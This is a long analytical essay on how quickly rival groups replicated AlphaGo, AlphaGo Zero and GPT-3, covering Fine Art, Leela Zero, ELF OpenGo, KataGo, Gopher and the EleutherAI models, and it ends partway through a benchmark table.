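By the time Fine Art could beat champions regularly, AlphaGo was much stronger than the version in the paper. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a new version, AlphaGo Master, played 60 online games against top professionals, including three against Ke Jie, and won them all. Fine Art won 90% of such games from February. A program with that win rate would have about one chance in 550 of winning 60 in a row (0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0018).

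Elo ratings give a rough estimate of how far Fine Art was behind AlphaGo. Winning 90% of games corresponds to a lead of about 380 points. A participant in the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018) puts the top human at about 3,600, which would place Fine Art at around 3,980 in February 2017, about 240 points above the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and nearly 900 below Master. If AlphaGo improved steadily between those two versions, it passed 3,980 in about May 2016, nine months before Fine Art did. This estimate could easily be wrong, since results on a Go server may not be comparable with DeepMind's ratings, and most of Fine Art's opponents were presumably weaker than the top human.

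Rival teams had instructions only for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which DeepMind described in its January 2016 paper. DeepMind spent the next year making improvements that it had not yet published. Google DeepMind (2017) lists 176 GPUs for the version that played Fan Hui, 48 TPUs for the one that played Lee Sedol, and only four TPUs for Master, so a shortage of chips to play on was not what kept rivals behind Master.

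Master never played the rival programs, so their developers could not measure them against it directly either. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after it beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017, so there is no date on which anyone beat the current version. Nine months is a fair estimate of how long rivals took to match one of AlphaGo's early achievements, but none of them yet had the best Go program in the world.

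Fine Art eventually became much stronger than human champions. On 17 January 2018 it gave Ke Jie a two-stone handicap and won in 77 moves. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that since an upgrade a week earlier, it had won 30 of 34 games against professionals with that handicap. It is impossible to say whether this made it as strong as Master, since Master played all 60 of its games without a handicap.

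The upgrade came three months after DeepMind published the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a still stronger program that learned from self-play alone. Tencent may well have used that paper, but the only evidence is the timing, because the federation did not say what had changed in Fine Art. If it did, DeepMind's paper both set a higher standard for rival programs and showed them how to reach it.

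## AlphaGo Zero and its open-source replications

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced on 18 October 2017 that DeepMind had built a stronger Go program that used no human games. The program learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. A paper in *Nature* described the method at the same time, and DeepMind let people download some of the program's games. It released neither the code nor the trained weights, so anyone who wanted such a program had to write and train it from scratch. All the lags below are measured from 18 October 2017.

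### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how DeepMind trained it in a loop whose parts ran in parallel:

1. The best network so far plays games against itself, in rounds of 25,000.
2. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows promising moves to a new position, where the network proposes further moves and estimates the winner. These estimates replace the rollouts of the original AlphaGo.
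3. The program picks its move according to how often the search visited each option. It saves the position, the visit counts and, once the game is over, the winner. These records go into the replay buffer, a store of the latest 500,000 games.
4. Other machines repeatedly take 2,048 random positions from the buffer and adjust the network's weights.
5. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

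The adjustments in step 4 reduce this error:

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. The middle term is smallest when the network's probability pₐ for each move a equals the search probability πₐ. The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large.

The loop works because the program plays far better with search than without it. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with search. Each adjustment brings the network closer to the results of the search, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

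After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many layers for 40 days. This larger network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master.

### Computation in place of human games

Silver and colleagues wanted to avoid using human games because expert data can be expensive or unreliable, and may limit how good a program can become. To test this approach, they also trained a network of the same design on human games from the KGS server. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught one (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught program played better and overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours.

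A rival no longer needed human games, but it needed far more computing power to generate replacements through self-play. The original AlphaGo had learned from 160,000 human games, while AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in its three-day run and 29 million in its 40-day run.

Playing the games took nearly all the computation, but Silver and colleagues do not give the number of chips used for it. They report only that 64 GPUs updated the network. At 0.4 seconds a move, playing 4.9 million games of 150 to 200 moves each in three days would have required roughly 1,100 to 1,500 simultaneous searches. Go programmers reached a similar figure, more than 1,500 TPUs, in *Zero performance*, a mailing-list thread that began two days after the announcement.

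### Leela Zero and its volunteers

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had already written the Go program Leela, started that thread on 20 October. He had rebuilt the AlphaGo Zero network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. Another developer, David, replied that he hoped for something more modest, a commercial program at amateur 7-dan level after about six months of training on two GPUs.

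Pascutto released the code of Leela Zero on 25 October, one week after DeepMind's announcement, but without the network weights. Recomputing them would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, according to its documentation. That estimate fits the longer of DeepMind's two runs, since one graphics card would need about that long to play 29 million games of 185 moves each at ten seconds a move, the approximate speed given in the thread.

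Pascutto divided the work among volunteers. They downloaded a small program that fetched the latest network, played games in the background and uploaded the results to a central server. Some volunteers used free trials of cloud GPUs. Self-play can be divided this way because no game depends on another, so thousands of home computers can each play their own. Only the network updates have to happen in one place, and they take much less hardware.

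More than 500 machines generally took part. At the speed of the card that Pascutto timed, 500 machines would have needed 3.4 years to do 1,700 years of work. The volunteers saved time by starting with a single-layer network in November 2017 and moving up in stages to the size of DeepMind's larger network. They also corrected a small flaw in the original design that made the edge of the board easier for the network to detect when it played black.

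It is hard to say exactly when Leela Zero matched AlphaGo Zero, because the two never played each other. In spring 2018, the best open program was still well ahead of Leela Zero, winning 98.2% of games against its 25 April network. By February 2019, researchers at Facebook described Leela Zero as superhuman. By that assessment, the volunteers reached superhuman play no more than 16 months after AlphaGo Zero.

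Leela Zero had help from Facebook's stronger networks, which were used to generate some of the games in its training data. This was a form of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bugs had slowed learning in the first 10% to 15% of the volunteers' run.

### ELF OpenGo

Facebook had enough hardware to train a new program without volunteers, and its researchers reused the game engine from Darkforest. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that they trained a prototype in April 2018, about six months after DeepMind's announcement.

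The prototype played five games against each of four professionals, ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, and won all 20. It ran on a single GPU with 50 seconds a move, while the professionals could think for as long as they liked. Facebook paid them for playing and offered a large bonus for winning. Games typically took three to four hours, and the longest took more than six.

Twenty wins in a row are strong evidence that the program was better than its opponents. They imply a win rate of at least 86% (with 95% confidence), or a lead of about 320 Elo points. They are much weaker evidence that it equalled AlphaGo Zero, which had never lost to the program that beat Lee Sedol. Nobody could arrange a match between the two without DeepMind's weights. Tian and colleagues call their later model only "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's smaller networks.

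The prototype was also weak as a replication because Facebook's team had changed the code during training, so even they could not repeat the run. They then trained a second model from scratch and documented it properly. They used 2,000 GPUs to generate about 20 million games and eight more to update the network. Training lasted 16 days, and the model reached superhuman strength after nine.

No professional played the second model, so the nine-day figure is inferred from games against the prototype, which the second model eventually beat 60% of the time.

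By then Facebook could also use a better method, AlphaZero, which DeepMind had published in December 2017. AlphaZero was simpler than AlphaGo Zero and could also learn chess and shogi, a Japanese board game. It dropped the 400-game test, so every new network was used for self-play immediately. Tian and colleagues trained small networks for 12 hours with each method on their own hardware. The one trained with AlphaZero's method won all 100 games against the other.

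Facebook AI Research (2019) published the second model on 13 February 2019, with the code, the 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks. It acknowledged that most researchers would lack the computing power to repeat the training even with the code. Publishing the games helped, since generating them took the most computing power. DeepMind later released a reimplementation of AlphaZero as well (Birchfield, *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*).

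### What DeepMind's papers left out

The two DeepMind papers explain the algorithm clearly but omit several settings that a working program needs. Tian and colleagues had to choose these themselves:

| Missing detail | What it controls | Choice for ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant | How readily the search tries moves that it has seldom visited | 1.5, the best of three values in short training runs |
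| Virtual loss | A temporary penalty on moves under examination, so that parallel searches spread out | 1, the best of seven values in test games |
| AlphaZero's replay buffer | How many recent games the network learns from | 500,000, as in AlphaGo Zero |
| Move probabilities in training | Whether the network learns the search's full visit counts throughout a game, or only its top choice after move 30 | Full visit counts for every move |

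Some of these choices greatly affected playing strength. Against an identical program that used a virtual loss of 1, the prototype won only 22% of games with a value of 0.1 and 32% with a value of 2, although 0.5 did about as well as 1. A team with 2,000 GPUs trying to replicate the work could test such settings, but someone with two GPUs would have had to guess or wait for others to publish.

Other problems came from the software. Networks of this type rescale the numbers passing through each layer, using running averages from recent training. In standard software, these averages lagged behind the changing network, which weakened its play. The Facebook team fixed this by recalculating the averages after every 1,000 adjustments to the network.

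They also once mistakenly divided the move-prediction part of the training error by 362. The program still reached amateur dan level, but then improved extremely slowly. A bug like this is hard to find because the program appears to be learning.

Facebook's team lacked TPUs, and its GPUs ran the network much more slowly, so it put 32 self-play processes on each GPU and evaluated their positions together. Even then, each GPU worked at roughly half the speed of one of DeepMind's TPUs. A single game took about an hour, while a new network was ready every 10 to 15 minutes. The team therefore let games switch networks partway through, which did little harm. Dropping the pauses for synchronisation made self-play more than five times faster.

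### KataGo and the fiftyfold saving

KataGo, which David Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street, needed far less hardware. According to KataGo's documentation, the first serious run, in February 2019, lasted seven days on up to 35 GPUs and produced a program that was "just barely superhuman" at best. A second run, in May and June, lasted 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced a final model slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo's. KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo's final model.

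The lag was therefore 16 months to roughly superhuman play and 20 months to the strength of ELF OpenGo. Facebook had built its prototype in six months, but used around 70 times as many GPUs as KataGo later did.

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compares the cost of the training runs:

| Program | Hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs for several days | About 41 TPU-years |
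| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for 13 to 14 days | About 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, second run | About 27 GPUs for 19 days | About 1.4 GPU-years |

A TPU-year and a GPU-year are different amounts of computation. If AlphaZero's TPUs were about twice as fast as Facebook's GPUs, Facebook's 74 GPU-years would equal about 37 TPU-years. Replicating DeepMind's work would then have taken Facebook nearly as much computing power as DeepMind originally used.

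The comparison between ELF OpenGo and KataGo is more reliable because both used the same model of GPU, Nvidia's V100. KataGo needed about a fiftieth as much GPU time. But Wu's total covers only the successful run. It excludes the February run, which would add up to 0.7 GPU-years, and some smaller experiments.

One of Wu's changes, playout cap randomization, addresses a conflict in training over how many playouts, or tree-search simulations, to run per move. The network needs long searches to learn which moves are good, since a short search rarely improves on the network's first suggestion. But longer searches leave time for fewer games, and the network also needs many finished games to learn who is winning, because each game supplies only one result.

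KataGo searched thoroughly on a random quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest. After the first two days, the thorough searches were limited to 1,000 playouts and the quick ones to 200, so a turn averaged about 400, compared with 1,600 for ELF OpenGo. The network trained only on positions from the thorough searches, and the quick ones made each game finish sooner.

Wu also trained KataGo's network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board at the end of the game, as well as the winner. A player wins at Go by controlling more of the board, so the result depends on who owns each point. If the network misjudges a fight in one corner and loses, the ownership targets show which points it got wrong, which the loss alone would not, so it needs fewer games to correct the mistake.

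To measure each change, Wu removed it and trained for about two days:

| Change | How much longer training took without it |
|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 1.65 times |
| Global pooling, which lets the network use information from the whole board at once | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Playout cap randomization | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
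| Extra exploration, with its wasted moves removed from the training data | 1.25 times |

These factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects the tests understate the benefit, because several changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Differences in software and infrastructure may explain part of the rest. Wu could not check this by rerunning ELF OpenGo, because that would have taken thousands of GPUs.

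Another way to account for the saving is to compare how much work each program did in training. KataGo played 4.2 million games, about a fifth as many as ELF OpenGo, and used about a quarter as many playouts per move, which together reduced the work by a factor of about 19. KataGo also played at least half its games on smaller boards at first. Its first network needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation to run as its final one, while ELF OpenGo used a full-sized network from the start.

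Some of these ideas came from earlier programs. Leela Zero had also started with small networks, and Facebook had trained Darkforest to predict future moves. The Go-specific inputs partly reintroduced human knowledge by including information about ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn early but self-taught programs master late or never. KataGo matched the performance of an AlphaZero replication but was not an exact replication itself.

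### After the first match

The reduction in compute also let individuals train strong Go programs. According to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a blog post about the first run, anyone with a few GPUs could train a program from scratch to amateur dan level in a day or two. Wu later reported that several people had trained programs to a strong amateur level within days on a single GPU.

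Matching DeepMind's best result took longer, and it is impossible to date exactly. KataGo's third run, from December 2019 to June 2020, used up to 46 GPUs for most of its length, or about 18 GPU-years. It finished about 1,000 Elo points above the June 2019 network and clearly ahead of Leela Zero, which probably made it stronger than the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. But the two programs never played each other, and ratings calculated from different sets of opponents can't be compared reliably.

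Volunteers also began contributing training games to KataGo in November 2020, and they still do. According to the project's training site, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million games by November 2026. Five of them had supplied a third of the games, and only 62 people had contributed any in the most recent week.

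## GPT-3 and the large companies that matched it

Volunteers could train Leela Zero on home computers, but they couldn't have trained a model like GPT-3 that way, because it is too big for one chip and all the chips have to keep exchanging results. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) report in *Scaling Language Models* that the weights of Gopher, DeepMind's rival to GPT-3, and the running averages used to adjust them filled about 2,560 gigabytes of memory during training. Each core of DeepMind's TPUs had 16 gigabytes, so storing them took at least 160 cores. DeepMind trained the model across several clusters of 1,024 chips each. The first groups to match GPT-3 were therefore companies that owned this kind of hardware or could pay for it.

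### The models and their dates

The table lists GPT-3 and the main models of similar size that other companies trained before Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022. Most of the training dates and all of the comparisons are Cottier's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Training finished | Made public | Performance against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | About October 2019 | May 2020 | – |
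| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and partners | 207 billion | 5.0 × 10²² | About October 2020 | April 2021 | Worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | Between 5 × 10²² and 7 × 10²³ | By May 2021 | May 2021 | Possibly equal |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | Over 10²³ | About June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
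| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Over 10²³ | About July 2021 | October 2021 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 billion | 3.5 × 10²³ | About July 2021 | October 2021 | Probably similar |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | 260 billion | Close to GPT-3's | About September 2021 | December 2021 | Probably similar |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About November 2021 | April 2022 | Much better |

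HyperCLOVA is the hardest to rate because two estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of nearly 13. One database lists 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, without a source. Naver's press release mentions 560 billion tokens, which gives 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. HyperCLOVA worked in Korean, and Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan in Chinese, so nobody could compare them with GPT-3 on the same English tests, and their ratings are based mainly on training compute.

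Cottier counts nine "GPT-3-like" models before OPT-175B. These are the eight rivals in the table, minus PanGu-alpha, plus DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA-PT. But not all nine matched GPT-3. Cottier writes on the database's cover sheet that a GPT-3-like model used compute "comparable to or greater than GPT-3", but the working threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's total. LaMDA-PT met the threshold but probably performed worse than GPT-3, and Cottier gives HyperCLOVA only a 50% chance of being as good. The other seven probably matched GPT-3. DeepMind built two, and AI21 Labs, Inspur, Baidu, Google and the Microsoft–Nvidia partnership built one each.

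One of the study's dates also needs correcting. Rethink Priorities' summary says that other developers produced the nine models "as early as May 2021", but its own table dates Gopher to December 2020. Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021, so that is the date of the first announcement. DeepMind had finished Gopher five months earlier.

### Large models with too little text

PanGu-alpha had more parameters than GPT-3 but was clearly weaker. Huawei built it with the start-up Recurrent AI, Peking University and the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory. They trained the largest version on about 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, so it received about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. Cottier thinks they stopped there because they ran out of time or money, or hit a technical problem they couldn't fix. A lack of data was probably not the reason, because they had 1.1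 terabytes of text.

A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's paper on Chinchilla, shows why the extra parameters did not help. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third the penalty for having too little text. For four of the models, the formula gives these rounded values:

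| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | 207 billion | 40 billion | 0.06 | 0.44 | 2.19 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

DeepMind fitted the formula to its own models and text, so these numbers are only a rough guide to models trained on other text, especially Chinese text. Still, the shortage of text hurt PanGu-alpha far more than its extra parameters could help. By 2020 the large developers were all well past the point where adding parameters alone improved a model much.

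DeepMind tested this directly with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on nearly five times as much text, using about the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests. For example, it scored 79.0% against Gopher's 59.7% on questions about physical intuition, and 75.6% against 50.5% on recommending films. Gopher did better on a few tasks, such as interpreting ambiguous newspaper headlines (63.6% against 47.6%).

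The formula also predicts almost no difference between Gopher and GPT-3, although Gopher did much better in tests. Better training data may partly explain this. DeepMind removed repetitive and low-quality pages, and Rae and colleagues found that successive stages of this filtering improved performance.

### Gopher's two dates

The Gopher paper includes a model card, a standard description of a model, that dates Gopher to December 2020. According to the paper's appendix on computing, DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, or 38 days, in November and December. Training can't have finished before about 9 December, even if it began on 1 November. The replication lag from the GPT-3 paper of 28 May was therefore between six and a half and just over seven months. These dates are consistent with that of the dataset, which Rae and colleagues say DeepMind assembled in November 2020.

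Gopher clearly matched GPT-3. DeepMind tested it on 152 tasks, 124 of which had published results from other language models. Gopher beat the best of those results on 100 of the 124 tasks (81%). This was a higher standard than beating GPT-3 alone, because the comparison also included newer models. Scale helped most in reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less in logic and mathematics.

DeepMind published none of this until December 2021, more than 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. Public announcements suggested that AI21 Labs was the first to match GPT-3, in August 2021, or perhaps Naver in May. DeepMind had been ahead of both, but it published after them, and after Inspur, Microsoft and Nvidia too. By training date, the order was DeepMind, AI21 Labs, then Microsoft and Nvidia.

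Cottier estimates that nine months of the delay in publishing Gopher were avoidable, assuming that testing a model and writing the paper takes about three months. Three months may be too short for a paper with 152 tasks and long sections on toxic language and bias. Cottier also thinks DeepMind waited on purpose, based on a remark by Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, that the company withheld Gopher's code, data and weights to limit the spread of things that could cause harm.

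An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had also delayed the GPT-3 paper by months, and that the wait was tense because a rival might publish first. No rival did, which suggests that OpenAI had more time than it feared. Cottier's best guess, made with low confidence, is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019. If so, DeepMind finished its rival model 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3, twice the lag measured from the GPT-3 paper's publication.

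Google's delay was shorter. Cottier dates the end of PaLM's training to November 2021, five months before publication, and a researcher at another company guessed that Google could have published a couple of months sooner.

### Resources without conviction

Cottier thinks Google and DeepMind were delayed because they weren't convinced that making models bigger would bring predictable gains, even though they had the resources. There is good evidence that they had the resources. Gopher's training used only 12.8% of the tokens in DeepMind's dataset, so DeepMind had almost eight times as much text as it needed. Google trained PaLM with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). A company able to do that in 2021 presumably had the resources to train a model like GPT-3 in 2020. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, told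 Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but wasn't sure that building such a model would have been a priority.

They also had much of the information, because OpenAI researchers had published their scaling laws on 23 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Anyone who trusted those laws could have predicted that a much larger GPT-2 would have a lower loss. But the laws did not show what the larger model would be able to do, and a predicted loss is less persuasive than a working system.

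Even the GPT-3 paper attracted little public attention at first. OpenAI wrote it in a deliberately unexciting style and skipped the usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their peak until 11 July 2020. They peaked in the week of 19 July, after early users of the paid interface showed the model writing working code. A company persuaded by those demonstrations would have started work on a similar model about seven weeks after the paper came out.

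DeepMind was already working on larger language models when GPT-3 appeared. Irving, who had joined it from OpenAI in October 2019, said that this work began soon after he arrived, as part of research on keeping AI systems under human control. GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". So DeepMind was partly convinced before GPT-3 that larger models were worth building, and its seven-month lag leaves out the earlier work. Cottier also considers the speed exceptional. A company with the same chips but no such project would probably have taken longer.

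Conviction alone does not explain Google's dates as easily. If GPT-3 supplied the missing proof in May 2020, Google should have been able to move as fast as DeepMind, which had the same parent company, but PaLM finished training about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. That overstates how long Google needed to match GPT-3, because PaLM was a far more ambitious model, with over four times Gopher's training compute. Google was also scaling through sparse models, which use only part of the network for each token and can therefore have over a trillion parameters without an enormous training bill. By September 2021 it had also trained LaMDA-PT, a dense model with 137 billion parameters. Google clearly believed in large models by then, but it was not concentrating on building a better GPT-3. Cottier describes OpenAI as giving scaling the most attention, DeepMind less and Google the least.

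Microsoft fits the explanation less well. Before GPT-3 it held the record for the largest dense language model, and it supplied the GPU cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, so it had both the hardware and an interest in scaling. Yet its joint model with Nvidia came about 14 months after the GPT-3 paper. As OpenAI's existing partner, it may have felt little need for a model of its own. Engineering could also have slowed it down. Turc was not surprised by GPT-3's results but found them "impressive from an engineering point of view", which implies that such a large training job was difficult even for a company that believed in scaling.

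Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021, but it had installed new supercomputers only the previous October, five months after GPT-3 appeared. If it needed those machines, buying them took up a good part of its delay. Lack of conviction is a good explanation for why Google and DeepMind did not build GPT-3 first, but companies outside the leading laboratories had more to catch up on.

### If OpenAI had not published

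Cottier's estimate that, without OpenAI's papers, another group would have needed about six more months to find GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws began with a different quantity, how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than people in the field would have expected. Cottier averaged three answers:

| Basis | How early GPT-3 was | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
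| Growth among the models that used the most compute for their time | 2 months | 50% |
| A remark by one researcher who trains language models | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months. Cottier reduced it to six, partly because Turc had not been surprised by GPT-3 and partly because interest in language models had been growing since 2018. The 90% interval is wide, at one to 18 months, because Cottier knew little about DeepMind's and Google's plans. The six-month estimate is a judgement based on other rough judgements, and the two trend-based answers differ by almost two years.

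Cottier uses six months both for how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work and for how soon some other group would have matched GPT-3, and the two uses are hard to reconcile. If GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would otherwise have been ready around June 2021, 13 months after the GPT-3 paper. But if some group would have matched GPT-3 within six months, it would have done so by November 2020, before DeepMind finished Gopher even with GPT-3 speeding up its work.

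The shorter time is more plausible for the scaling laws. Researchers can find them by comparing many small models, and Rae and colleagues credit another group with independently finding similar laws for an older type of network. For GPT-3's capabilities, about a year seems more likely, still well within Cottier's interval. Nobody announced a comparable model in the 11 months after the paper, and a rival close to finishing one in May 2020 would have had good reason to publish quickly.

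### Money and former OpenAI staff

Cottier is 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known developer of a model in its class was either a company with more than $10 million that did machine-learning research, or a group working with one. Universities, independent groups and government laboratories did not build such a model alone, but governments did help. Peng Cheng Laboratory provided computing power for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and French state agencies paid for the computing behind BLOOM, an open model led by the company Hugging Face.

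The cases in Cottier's survey mostly support the finding. The weakest case is GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced in August 2022. The start-up Zhipu AI paid for its training, but Cottier found no figures for Zhipu's finances and assumed the company had more than $10 million because it could afford the training. The finding also covers only announced models, so it would exclude a secret government project.

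Ten million dollars is not much for a technology company. Naver had assets of about $13 billion, but AI21 Labs had raised only $34.5 million when it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and spent a few million of that on training. It still matched GPT-3 sooner than Google did. Cottier guesses that thousands of companies could have afforded the computing power, but only a handful used it to train a model like GPT-3. Universities and hobbyists didn't have the money, but the other companies must have lacked the people or the interest.

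People who had worked at OpenAI could supply both. Irving brought experience of its language models to DeepMind seven months before the GPT-3 paper. Several of GPT-3's creators, including Tom Brown, the paper's first author, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic had no public model until 2023 and is missing from Cottier's count. A commenter on the study guessed that Anthropic had privately matched GPT-3 by mid-2021, about six months after the company started. That would be at about the same time as AI21 Labs, but there is no evidence beyond the commenter's guess.

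Some knowledge also spread without anyone changing jobs. At least two people at leading laboratories told Cottier that unpublished results sometimes leak from one laboratory to another. A rival could therefore have heard about GPT-3 before May 2020, so its true lag may be longer than the published dates suggest. The paper's date hardly mattered for Anthropic's founders, who already knew how to build GPT-3 and needed only money, chips and a new team.

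## Open replications of GPT-3, from GPT-J to BLOOM

GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, was much easier to copy. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the largest version. Two graduate students at Brown University trained their own version on TPUs that Google lent them and released it that August, six months after the announcement. One of them told Shevlane that Google lent the TPUs because it wanted to test its systems and encourage research papers that depended on its chips. In September, Nvidia published Megatron-LM, software for training models like GPT-2 across many GPUs. The same graduate student thought a high school student could train such a model with this code and enough money.

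OpenAI had also kept GPT-2's training text private. The Brown students rebuilt it from web pages linked on Reddit and published the result as OpenWebText. An enlarged version later became part of the Pile, a text collection used to train most of GPT-3's open rivals.

GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-2, and OpenAI did not release any version of it, even a small one, for download.

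### EleutherAI and the Pile

EleutherAI, a volunteer group, formed in July 2020 to build a GPT-3 that anyone could use. Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, later told a US Senate forum that the founders expected technologies like GPT-3 to be the future of AI and felt that withholding them stifled innovation.

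The group first needed training text. At the end of 2020 it published the Pile, a collection of 825 gibibytes (about 886 gigabytes) of text from 22 sources. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) says the collection includes research papers, patents, court opinions, books, film subtitles, computer code and emails from the energy company Enron. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only on web pages, books and Wikipedia.

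EleutherAI made the Pile without funding, and companies with far more money soon used it. AI21 Labs privately confirmed to Black and colleagues that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B. Anyone who wanted to replicate GPT-3 after 2020 could download much of the text they needed.

### Six open models

Between March 2021 and August 2022, EleutherAI and three other developers announced these models:

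| Model | Released | Parameters | Training text | Hardware | Supplier of the hardware | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | The Pile | TPUs | Google | Anyone |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | The Pile | TPUs | Google | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | The Pile | 96 A100 GPUs | CoreWeave | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Public collections, including part of the Pile | 992 A100 GPUs | Microsoft (rented by Meta) | Approved researchers, for non-commercial use |
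| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | ROOTS, in 59 languages | 384 A100 GPUs | French state agencies | Anyone who accepted limits on its use |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | English and Chinese text | 768 A100 GPUs | Zhipu AI | Approved applicants |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chip, which the A100 succeeded. EleutherAI built the first three models, and none came near GPT-3's full size. Meta rented its GPUs from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, as Microsoft announced in May 2022. The other developers depended on sponsors, which had different reasons for supporting them.

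For its first two models, EleutherAI used the Google programme that had helped the Brown students. The programme could not supply enough TPUs for a model of GPT-3's size, so the group turned to CoreWeave, which was starting a cloud computing business. CoreWeave planned to buy GPUs and rent them to people training large models, but none of its staff knew what those customers would need. EleutherAI tested the hardware and told CoreWeave what it learned. In return, CoreWeave let the group use its GPUs to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI released for free. According to Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, the group spent none of its own money on computing.

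### GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

A 20-billion-parameter model is too big to train on one GPU, so Black and colleagues divided the work in three ways. They split the network's layers into four consecutive groups (pipeline parallelism) and split the arithmetic within each layer between two GPUs (tensor parallelism). One copy of the model therefore filled a single server, whose eight GPUs could exchange results quickly. Each of the 12 servers trained a copy on different text, and the servers pooled their weight adjustments (data parallelism).

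Training took 1,830 hours, or 76 days, which comes to 20 GPU-years. The model processed about 470 billion tokens in that time. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, it used about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-3's total. (Cottier gives 5.0 × 10²² in one place and 9.3 × 10²² in another.)

Black and colleagues could not test many settings at full size, so they chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for the 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. They also found a mistake in their code, but too late to restart. Later tests on small models suggested that the mistake did no harm.

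OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in several sizes and sold access to four of them. It did not confirm how large these were, but Black and colleagues take the one called Curie to be the 6.7-billion-parameter version and Davinci to be the full model. They tested all four, along with their own models, without giving any worked examples:

| Test | GPT-J | GPT-3 Curie | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
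| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.3% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
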